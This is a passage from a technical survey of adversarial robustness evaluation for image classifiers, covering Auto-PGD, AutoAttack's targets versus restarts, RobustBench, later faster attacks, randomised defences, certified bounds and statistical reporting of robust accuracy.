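Auto-PGD needs no tuning because it adjusts its own step size. A 100-step run checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the previous checkpoint, unless it did so at that checkpoint. With the common budget of 8 levels, the step size starts at 16 levels, and four halvings bring it down to 1. Each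 move also keeps a quarter of the previous move as momentum.

After each halving, the run goes back to the best point it has found. Croce and Hein call this a restart too, but it happens within a single run and draws no new starting point.

### Why targets replaced restarts

An earlier version of AutoAttack gave each of its three gradient-based attacks five random restarts, and the introduction to Croce and Hein's paper still describes it that way. The 2020 revision removed the restarts and ran two of the attacks against nine target classes each, mainly because nine targets had beaten five restarts on almost every network for colour images. Computation was also a concern for FAB, whose untargeted version is impractical on ImageNet.

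Restarts had done better on MNIST, but Square Attack was stronger there than either version of Auto-PGD, so dropping restarts barely weakened the suite. The cross-entropy attack stayed untargeted because it is widely used and works best against randomised defences.

The revised suite still varies its starting points a little. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) notes that the official code has no option to turn off random initialisation. But Auto-PGD makes only one run against each target class, so if the run aimed at the right target starts badly, another part of the suite has to find the adversarial example.

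This weakness made little difference on the networks from Mądry's group. AutoAttack reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.04%, while Gowal's group reduced it to 44.03%, a difference of one image, using up to 200,000 steps per image. On the more rugged MNIST network, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 88.50%, compared with 88.18% for the combined attacks of Gowal's group.

### An audit of 49 defences

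Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers and compared the results with the robust accuracy reported in those papers. AutoAttack gave a lower figure for 48 of the networks, and the median drop over all 49 was 3.9 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. Some of the original figures came from only part of the test set, which could explain a few of the smallest differences but not the large ones.

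The exception was a CIFAR-10 network by Qin and colleagues, who had reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%. AutoAttack gave 52.84%, a difference of three images. Qin's group had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps for each surviving image.

Those 180 runs may have had targets, although Croce and Hein do not say whether they did. Gowal was one of the network's authors, and Gowal's group also used 180 runs for MultiTargeted on CIFAR-10, with 20 for each wrong class. If Qin's group did the same, the only evaluation that AutoAttack failed to improve on used both restarts and targets.

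### How badly each attack can fail

The audit also gives results for each of the four attacks alone. The last column below shows the largest gap in accuracy between each attack and the best single attack on the same network.

| Attack | Networks where it beat the authors' figure | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89.5 points |
| Auto-PGD, nine targets | 45 of 49 | 11.9 points |
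| FAB, nine targets | 39 of 49 | 58.8 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70.9 points |

These shortfalls come from the paper's main results. One of the additional networks in the appendix kept 88.55% accuracy under Square Attack and 0.01% under targeted Auto-PGD.

The cross-entropy attack failed worst on a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues. It left the network with 89.48% accuracy, which would have ranked it as the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the audit, but targeted Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. On the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry's group, cross-entropy left 44.75% accuracy and targeted Auto-PGD left 44.28%, so testing cross-entropy only on networks like that one would not have shown how badly it could fail.

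Targeted Auto-PGD was the most reliable of the four attacks, but its nine runs all use the same kind of loss and depend on gradients. It did worst on the network by Xiao and colleagues, where gradients are of little use. FAB did not reduce that network's accuracy at all from its clean value of 79.28%.

Combining the attacks helped most on defences whose robustness had been greatly overestimated. On 19 of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the full suite lowered accuracy by at most 0.30 points more than targeted Auto-PGD alone. On the other six, it lowered accuracy by a further 0.65 to 4.26 points. For all six, the originally reported robust accuracy was more than 20 points above AutoAttack's figure.

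### RobustBench

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as the common test for its leaderboards, so the rankings depend largely on targeted attacks run without restarts. When Croce and colleagues described the project, the leaderboards were based on more than 120 evaluations. The leaderboards exclude classifiers whose gradients with respect to the input are zero.

The maintainers want the best known robust accuracy for each network, so they also accept results from other attacks. They particularly welcome adaptive attacks, which a tester designs to exploit the weaknesses of one defence, especially where AutoAttack warns that its figure may be too high. According to a copy of the project's documentation at Ecosyste.ms, these attacks are meant to keep new defences from adapting too closely to AutoAttack.

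The CIFAR-10 table has separate columns for the AutoAttack result and the best known result. An older copy in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, lists one network's robust accuracy as 58.63% in the first column and 58.50% in the second. The second figure comes from the network's original evaluation, which added MultiTargeted to AutoAttack. Adding it caused the network to misclassify 13 more images, if the test covered the usual 10,000.

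The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 count reached 75.28% robust accuracy, but accuracy is much lower on harder data sets. Among the leading networks that Xie and colleagues took from RobustBench, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.68% on CIFAR-100 and 58.31% on ImageNet, where the perturbation budget is only half as large. A more recent CIFAR-100 network by Amini and colleagues had about 44% robust accuracy in tests by Al-Najjar and Jelasity.

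The leaderboards may be missing some recent defences. The project's code repository had not been updated for 11 months when Ecosyste.ms checked it in February 2026.

### Changing the loss during a run

AutoAttack is slow on robust networks, so several later proposals try to get most of the benefit of nine targets from a single run.

Antoniou and colleagues divide a run into two or three equal stages and use a different loss in each. The three-stage version starts with cross-entropy, switches to the margin loss and ends with the untargeted DLR loss. Each stage begins where the last one stopped, so the earlier stages work like a longer search for a good starting point.

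In the group's small example with a linear three-class classifier, a run on the margin loss gets stuck. A run on cross-entropy finds an error, and so does a run that switches from one loss to the other.

The group tested 25 networks with 100 steps per run and no restarts. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss always beat either loss alone, and on most networks it lowered accuracy by roughly one to two points more than the margin loss alone. Switching between the margin and DLR losses made almost no difference, probably because the two are similar.

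The alternating attack also beat untargeted, single-run versions of AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks on all 15 CIFAR-10 networks, by an average of 0.42 points over the best of the three. The comparison was fair at equal compute, but it left out the nine targets that make AutoAttack strong. Five of the networks also appear in Croce and Hein's audit, so the alternating attack can be compared with the targeted attack on those five. The alternating runs below used three losses and a shrinking step size.

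| CIFAR-10 network | Alternating losses, 1 run | Alternating losses, 5 runs | Auto-PGD, 9 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.72% | 59.67% | 59.54% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 55.20% | 55.13% | 54.94% |
| TRADES | 53.26% | 53.19% | 53.10% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 49.87% | 49.68% | 49.32% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 45.17% | 45.00% | 44.85% |

One alternating run comes within 0.16 to 0.55 points of the targeted attack while using a ninth of the steps. Four more runs close only part of the gap. The method therefore uses no targets and makes restarts optional, though the extra runs gain only 0.03 to 0.19 points across all 15 networks.

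The attack by Al-Najjar and Jelasity, described earlier, also switches from cross-entropy to the DLR loss. It was five to eight times as fast as the nine-target attack in tests with one run per image. In tests with five restarts on four networks from RobustBench, it came within 0.16 points of the targeted attack but was only 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast. Most of the time saved therefore depends on dropping restarts as well as targets.

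Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest using their attack in place of untargeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss in AutoAttack. But the standard suite for deterministic networks already uses the targeted version of Auto-PGD, which was slightly stronger than their attack in every test. Their attack is better suited to a quick first test than to replacing the targeted runs.

### Testing a million images

The Probability Margin Attack by Xie and colleagues (2024) also replaces the nine targets with one untargeted run. It was nearly as strong as AutoAttack in the tests described earlier, and on one large ImageNet transformer it took 718 seconds, about 3% of AutoAttack's 22,328 seconds.

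The attack allows restarts, but the group recommends a single run. It compared one, two and five runs on six networks, using 100 steps in total each time, and one run was best on every network. Five runs left accuracy 0.23 to 0.46 points higher than one run did. Each of the five runs had only 20 steps, so the tests do not show whether additional 100-step runs would help.

For a more thorough test, the group adds nine-target Auto-PGD, which brings back multiple targets but still uses no restarts. This combination lowered accuracy by 0.02 to 0.15 points more than AutoAttack on all 29 networks, in about a quarter of the time. Combining 17 attacks on ten CIFAR-10 networks lowered accuracy by 0.07 to 0.18 points more than AutoAttack on nine of them and by 0.99 points more on the tenth, so AutoAttack's figure can be almost a point too high even on a leading network.

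Xie's group developed the fast attack to test networks on a million images. The group took the images from a large collection of captioned pictures and removed broken, meaningless and unusual ones. The images have no ImageNet labels, so the group counted a classifier as robust if the attack could not change its original answer, right or wrong. By this measure, the robustness of five leading ImageNet networks fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test set to below 19% on the new images.

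The number of images probably had little to do with this drop, because robust accuracy under AutoAttack was only 16.3% to 17.6% on a random sample of 10,000, used because the attack was too slow for the full set. More likely, the new images differ from those the networks trained on, so the networks' original answers are easier to change. The fast attack makes it practical to run such tests on many more images.

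### Choosing a suite by automatic search

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed a way to choose the attacks and divide the computation automatically. Their method uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error. The results give an estimate of robust accuracy at every perturbation budget, whereas AutoAttack tests one budget at a time.

The group started with a pool of seven such attacks, including a version of Auto-PGD that shrinks its budget after each success and enlarges it after each failure. Each attack could also make targeted runs against the nine leading wrong classes, and most could make five random restarts. The group counted each forward or backward pass as one query and allowed up to 1,000 queries per run.

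A search algorithm then built a suite from this pool. It started with no attacks and repeatedly made the addition that improved the suite most per extra query. It measured improvement by how close the suite came to the entire pool's best results on 17 training networks, over all perturbation sizes. The table shows how it divided 12,000 queries for four ways of limiting the perturbation.

| Limit on | First untargeted runs | Restarts | Targeted runs |
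|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any value ($\ell_\infty$) | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |
| Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| Sum of all changes ($\ell_1$) | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| Number of values changed ($\ell_0$) | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |

The suites include both restarts and targets, but under the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit the search used 87 times as many queries for restarts as for targets. Targets did better on nearly every network for colour images in the earlier comparisons, but those comparisons counted errors within one fixed perturbation limit, while the search rewarded small adversarial changes at all sizes. A minimum-norm attack may also depend less on targets to choose a class, since FAB gained much less from them than Auto-PGD did.

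The rules of the search may also have put targets at a disadvantage. A run against a lower-ranked class could not receive more queries than the run against the class above it. If only the fifth class was useful, the search first had to add four runs that gained nothing. The search judged one addition at a time, so it could easily miss such a combination.

The results on 13 other networks suggest that targets still matter at a fixed budget. Over the whole range of perturbation sizes, the new $\ell_\infty$ suite matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13. At the standard budget, it did so on only five and was 0.2 points worse on average, although AutoAttack averaged at most 6,691 queries per image on each network. The gap is about two of the 1,000 images tested per network, so it is weak evidence. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, where the search chose a more even mix, the new suite matched or beat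 AutoAttack on all 13 networks at the standard budget.

A tester can also run the test in stages, because the suites cover 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries and each larger suite extends the smaller one. If a new defence already looks weaker after 4,000 queries than an established one does after 12,000, more queries on the new defence alone cannot reverse that result, though more queries on both might.

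The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, with no equivalent of Square Attack. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their suites do not properly test defences that hide their gradients or use non-differentiable components.

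## How far the resulting estimate can be trusted

Random restarts, multiple targets and automatic attack suites all lower the upper bound on robust accuracy, but none of them shows how far the bound still is above the true value. If accuracy hardly falls with further restarts, this shows at most that more runs of the same attack would find little, although many testers take it to mean that the bound is close to the true value.

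### What surviving R runs shows

Suppose an image has survived $R$ runs, each of which had the same chance $p$ of breaking it. The probability of surviving all of them is $(1-p)^R$. Large values of $p$ make this outcome very unlikely, so the tester can rule them out. The largest value that still leaves a 5% chance of survival satisfies

$$(1-p)^R = 0.05 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/R} \approx \frac{3}{R}$$

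The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, $p$ is below about 26% after ten runs, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000.

The bound on $p$ never reaches zero, so it cannot rule out an adversarial example, and robust accuracy depends on whether one exists. An adversarial example reached from one start in 10,000 counts as much as one reached from every start. The value of $p$ also depends on the attack, so a low bound for one loss does not apply to another.

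The 95% applies to one image at a time. If a test set contains 1,000 images with $p = 0.03$, about 48 of them will survive 100 runs, and nothing in the results distinguishes those 48 from truly robust images.

The runs do allow a short forecast. For this the tester has to complete all $R$ runs on every image, without stopping at the first success, and count the images that exactly one run broke. The expected count is

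$$\sum_i R\,p_i(1-p_i)^{R-1}$$

which is $R$ times the number of new images that the last run was expected to add. If 40 images fell to exactly one of twenty runs, the twentieth run added about two new images on average, and the next should add slightly fewer. This says little about the thousandth run. Of 400 images with $p = 0.001$, only about eight would appear in the count after twenty runs, while 392 would still look robust.

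### Flat curves in published evaluations

Several papers have nevertheless used a flat curve as evidence. *MemLoss* (2025), for example, treats its nearly flat curve as a sign that its network does not mask gradients.

In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) drew the same conclusion about a network that adds random noise to its internal signals and takes a majority vote over 100 noisy answers. Ten restarts lowered its accuracy by 0.04 points. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) tried nine restarts on a network trained with noisy images and a penalty on large logits, and described the drop of about 2.4 points as slight.

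All three papers also ran other tests, which show what lay below the plateau.

| CIFAR-10 network | One run | With restarts | Other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addepalli and colleagues, smoothed network | 54.61% | 54.57% (10) | 51.00% (six attacks) |
| Addepalli and colleagues, comparison network | 53.92% | 53.92% (10) | 49.80% (six attacks) |
| Shafahi and colleagues | 52.30% | 49.86% (9) | 40.94% (1,000 steps) |
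| *MemLoss*, main network | not given | 52.97% (5) | 49.79% (AutoAttack) |

On the comparison network, the curve was perfectly flat, but the estimate was still at least 4.1 points too high because the curve had levelled off at the limit of PGD on one loss.

Adding restarts barely changed the logit-squeezing network's accuracy, but raising the number of steps from the standard 20 to 1,000 lowered it by more than 11 points. A run that stops too early from one start will usually do so from any other. Comparing the effects of restarts and steps is not quite fair, since nine runs of 20 steps take far less computation than one run of 1,000. But a tester who looked only at restarts would have ranked this network above the adversarially trained one by Mądry's group, which kept 45.84% accuracy under the 20-step attack. Shafahi and colleagues concede that their network is the less robust of the two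 under the longer attack.

A similar doubt applies to the results in *Self-Progressing Robust Training* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which trained networks on noisy and blended images with softened labels, without using attacks. On the larger network, ten restarts lowered accuracy only from 64.58% to 64.32%. On a smaller one, though, accuracy fell from 62.24% at 20 steps to 58.93% at 100 and 57.9% at 200, so adding steps was still lowering accuracy when the test ended.

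Using a plateau to rule out gradient masking has a more basic problem. If a network's gradients are zero everywhere, every run fails, and the curve is flat from the first run onwards. Atzmon's network kept almost 79% accuracy after five restarts for roughly this reason. A steep curve suggests a rugged loss surface, but both a robust network and a badly masked one would produce a flat curve.

The better evidence against gradient masking in these papers comes from searches that don't use gradients. *MemLoss* reports results for AutoAttack, which includes such a search, and Addepalli and colleagues found such a search much weaker than their gradient attacks.

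A reader also cannot correct for the plateau by subtracting a standard amount. In the *MemLoss* tests, switching from five restarts of PGD to AutoAttack lowered measured accuracy by 2.3 points for an ordinary adversarially trained network and by 5.5 points for a network trained with a variant called MART.

The number of restarts is an equally poor guide when the attacks differ. On MNIST under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, one start of Matyasko and Chau's minimum-norm attack did better than 100 starts of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, against both an undefended network and an adversarially trained one.

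### ME-Net and noisy gradients

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed *ME-Net*, a defence that deletes a random share of an image's pixels and reconstructs the missing values before classifying it. The simple large-scale structure of natural images survives this process, and the group hoped that an attacker's finely arranged changes would not. The defence chooses a new random set of pixels to delete each time it processes an image.

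The group combined the defence with adversarial training and reported 52.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a single attack run of 1,000 steps. The attack replaced the reconstruction with a simple stand-in during the backward pass. An appendix also tests restarts, using runs of 100 steps and the worst-case rule.

| Runs of 100 steps | ME-Net | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.5% | 45.1% |
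| 10 | 48.7% | 43.4% |
| 20 | 47.2% | 42.7% |
| 50 | 44.8% | 41.7% |

Yang and colleagues wrote that restarts can lower accuracy by a few percent and that ME-Net still came out ahead. The table supports both statements, but ME-Net's lead had shrunk from 8.4 points to 3.1, and its accuracy was still falling at fifty runs.

Croce and Hein then attacked the same defence with a different gradient, the average of 20 gradients computed at each step, each with a fresh mask. One run of Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 30.1% accuracy, and the combined attacks left 26.3%, half the original figure. The single run needed 2,000 gradient evaluations per surviving image, compared with 5,000 for the fifty restarts.

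Averaging gradients reduces the noise from the random mask. Suppose the average gradient at some pixel is 1 and the mask adds noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single gradient then has the right sign about 63% of the time. Averaging 20 gradients reduces the standard deviation to about 0.67, and the sign is then right about 93% of the time. A restart changes the starting point, but the gradients it follows are just as noisy. Auto-PGD also sets its own step size, so averaging may not account for the whole difference.

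Randomness does not always weaken an attack this much. Addepalli and colleagues attacked their smoothed network using averages of 10, 50 and 100 gradients and measured accuracies of 54.4% to 54.6%, slightly above the 54.0% from the ordinary attack. Averaging did not strengthen the attack, so the noise had evidently left the gradient usable.

### Random answers that look like successful attacks

Restarts can also make a randomised classifier look less robust than it is. Suppose such a classifier labels an image correctly 99% of the time, whatever the attacker does to it within the budget. If the tester checks the answer once at the end of each of 50 runs, the probability that every answer is correct is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. If the tester checks after each of 100 steps in every run, at least one of the 5,000 answers is almost certain to be wrong. The unchanged image would also fail if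 it were checked that many times, so the failure is not due to the attack.

Whether the low figure is wrong depends on what the attacker can do. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) considers an attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly and needs only one error. If the classifier is right with probability $p$ on each try, it is right on all $N$ tries with probability $p^N$. A classifier that fixes its random choices once gives the same answer every time, so repeating the input does not help the attacker. In the paper's experiments, a randomised defence became less robust than its deterministic counterpart as the attacker made more attempts.

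A low accuracy estimate from many runs reflects a real weakness if the attacker can also make many attempts, but it understates the classifier's accuracy against an attacker who gets only one. In both cases, the tester should separate errors that the perturbation causes from errors the classifier would have made anyway.

The remedy for this problem is to take the input that the attack found, classify it many more times with fresh randomness, and report the average accuracy. Averaging gradients improves the search for that input but does not change how results are counted. Croce and Hein evaluated randomised defences five times and reported the mean and standard deviation. When several attacks had produced candidates for an image, they used the one that did best on average over the five evaluations.

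The estimate can still have a small bias if the tester chooses and scores a candidate on the same evaluations. For example, if the classifier gets each of 50 candidates for one image wrong 1% of the time, and the tester evaluates each candidate five times, there is a 92% chance that at least one candidate causes an error. That candidate then appears to succeed at least 20% of the time. Scoring the chosen candidate on new evaluations removes the bias.

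Addepalli and colleagues avoided chance errors by drawing a set of noise vectors in advance and using the same set throughout a series of attacks, which makes the classifier deterministic during the test. The result describes the classifier with those vectors fixed. An attack could in principle find inputs that work only against the chosen vectors, so retesting with new noise is still worthwhile.

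The attacks may need changes too. Croce and Hein altered Square Attack so that it accepted a change only if it helped on average over 20 evaluations. They left out the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack because it stops at or just past the point where the classifier's answer changes, so a slightly different random draw can undo the error.

### Attacks checked against proofs

Certification can check an attack's estimate without relying on another attack. One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's audit has a proven lower bound of 93.32% on its robust accuracy, so we can see how loose each attack's estimate is.

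| Evidence | Robust accuracy | Images above the proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 96.38% | 306 |
| Auto-PGD, nine targets | 94.88% | 156 |
| Auto-PGD, five restarts | 94.77% | 145 |
| Square Attack | 93.97% | 65 |
| AutoAttack | 93.96% | 64 |
| Proof | 93.32% | 0 |

The true robust accuracy lies between 93.32% and 93.96%. The attack with nine targets therefore missed at least 92 breakable images, and the attack with five restarts missed at least 81. Their results differ by only 11 images, so comparing them would not have revealed that both estimates were about a percentage point too high. The search without gradients broke nearly every image that the full suite broke.

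Few networks allow such a close check. This one's designers trained it with proofs in mind.

Exact verification goes further. If its search finishes, it either finds an adversarial example for the image or proves that none exists. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative values with zero. For any fixed set of active units, the network is linear. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) represents each unit's state by a variable that is either 0 or 1 and gives the problem to an optimisation program. Such programs usually work by branch and bound, which splits the possible states into groups, calculates how high a wrong class could possibly score in each group, and discards the groups in which no wrong class can win.

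Because the paper had exact answers about which MNIST images could be broken, it could measure how many of them PGD broke. PGD's success rate was very high when the smallest successful change was far below the budget $\epsilon$, but dropped sharply as that change approached $\epsilon$.

The proposed explanation is that a run succeeds only if it starts at a point from which the steps lead uphill to an error. When the nearest error is close to the original image, errors tend to fill more of the box and more starts lead to them. When the nearest error is just inside the edge of the box, errors may occupy only a small pocket.

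Factors other than distance also matter. In the first one-dimensional example, if the errors began at −0.99 instead of −2/3, half the starts would still reach them, as long as the bottom of the V stayed at zero. But on real networks, the images that PGD misses seem to cluster near the limit of the budget.

The paper points out that somebody could therefore train a network to have most of its adversarial examples just inside the budget, so that it looks robust under PGD but isn't. Adversarial training might do a little of this by accident, since it corrects the errors its own attack can find, but the experiment did not test that.

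### Sampling error

Attacks are expensive, so many tests use only part of the test set. If a share $a$ of $n$ randomly chosen images survives, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about 3.1 points either way. With 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.5 points. By comparison, going from one restart to twenty lowered accuracy by 0.41 points in the *MemLoss* test.

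A sample may happen to contain too many easy or too many hard images, and a larger sample reduces this error. But a larger sample does not correct for a weak attack, which always makes accuracy look too high. A paper can therefore report a narrow confidence interval around an accuracy that is ten points too high.

The spread between repeated evaluations is a separate quantity. For ME-Net, Croce and Hein give a standard deviation of 0.85 points over five evaluations, which reflects the random masks. The test used 1,000 images, so the standard error from the choice of images is about 1.4 points, and neither source of variation could explain a fall of 26.5 points.

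Comparisons are much sharper when both tests use the same images. Suppose two networks keep 52% and 50% accuracy on 1,000 images. If each was tested on its own random sample, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, and a 2-point gap means little. If both faced the same 1,000 images, most images give the same result for both networks and contribute nothing to the difference. Only the disagreements matter. Let $b$ be the share of images on which only the first network survives and $c$ the share on which only the second does. The difference is $b - c$, with a standard error of

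$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If $b$ is 4% and $c$ is 2%, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so the same 2-point gap is fairly good evidence.

Extra restarts on the same images can only break more of them, so $c$ is zero. If they break ten more images out of 1,000, accuracy on those images falls by exactly 1 point, and the standard error of about 0.3 points matters only when generalizing to other images. It is therefore unfortunate that the test of Hendrycks's network with 1,000 restarts lacked a single-run figure for the same subset. If that subset had shown a drop of 4.3 points, the standard error would have been about 0.6 points.

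These formulas assume that the test images were not used in building the network. *MemLoss* chose which version of each network to keep by running 20-step PGD on the test set during training, which favours versions that happen to do well on those images against that attack. The resulting bias is probably small with 10,000 images, but many of the differences between defences are also small. Addepalli and colleagues instead set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images for this choice.

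### Attacks designed for one defence

Adding restarts, targets or images does not change the basic form of the attack. If a defence interferes with that form of attack, the tester has to find out how and design an attack that avoids the interference.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes this work for thirteen published defences, whose designers had already tried tailored attacks on them. The researchers searched each defence's original description and source code for reasons it might still fail. They then usually constructed a loss on which gradient ascent could succeed, chose a way to maximise it, and revised both after seeing how the attack went. They circumvented all thirteen defences, mostly without elaborate methods, but add that some of the underlying techniques may still improve robustness in another form.

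An attack tailored to a defence can still be weak. Yang and colleagues designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net, one that attacked a reconstructed version of the image and one that changed only the image's large-scale structure. The adversarially trained version kept 62.5% accuracy against the first and 74.7% against the second, which they took as a sign of robustness. But the ordinary attack had already reduced accuracy to 52.8%, so the tailored attacks added nothing to the evidence. Neither dealt with ME-Net's randomness, which turned out to be its weak point.

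A defence can also change what counts as a successful attack. Some classifiers refuse to answer when they are unsure, so an attacker needs an input that the classifier accepts and gets wrong. Addepalli and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network with such a rule. They measured accuracy over the images that the network accepted and labelled correctly under every attack, plus those it accepted and got wrong under at least one. Accuracy was 63.38% under a set of five attacks that closely resembled AutoAttack, and 53.01% under a different set that included a multiple-target attack and attacks on the margin between classes. The group suggests that margin attacks do better here because the refusal rule depends on the network's confidence, and these attacks push for a confident wrong answer.

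Carlini and colleagues offer a checklist of common mistakes in robustness tests but warn that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could satisfy every item, and adversarial training by Mądry's group, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not satisfy them all. Croce and Hein add that researchers who try to follow the guidelines can still evaluate defences poorly. They regard AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, to which tailored attacks can be added.

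### What to report

Doldo and colleagues write that most papers leave restarts out of their tests because of the computation they require. When a paper does include them, the reader needs enough detail to work out what the reported figure bounds.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Steps per run and step size | Short runs can all stop too early, whatever their starting points |
| Number of runs, including the first | "Ten restarts" can mean ten runs, eleven, or ten for each setting |
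| Targets and how the tester chose them | One random target is a much weaker test than all wrong classes |
| Loss | A plateau on cross-entropy may lie several points above the result for another loss |
| Distribution of starting points | Starts that lie close together lead to similar runs |
| Rule for combining runs | Averages and worst cases measure different things |
| Accuracy after each run | A curve that is still falling shows that the test ended too soon |

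The rule for combining runs is easy to leave out, and without it a result can be impossible to interpret. Cheng and colleagues report that an adversarially trained network kept 36.29% accuracy under one run of 100 steps and 36.8% under ten such runs. Under the worst-case rule, accuracy cannot be higher over ten runs than over one of those ten. The single run may have been a separate one with a different random start, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 images. The ten-run figure may be an average, or some other setting may have changed.

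For a randomised classifier, the report should also state how many gradients the attack averaged at each step and how many times the tester re-evaluated the final input. If the test used only part of the data, the report should identify the images. A list of which images survived each run takes up little space and lets others make paired comparisons, combine the results with those of a new attack, and count the images that were misclassified in only one run.

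The most useful thing to publish is the trained network, with the code for the defence. Carlini and colleagues mention an earlier study of defences from a 2018 conference, in which rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.
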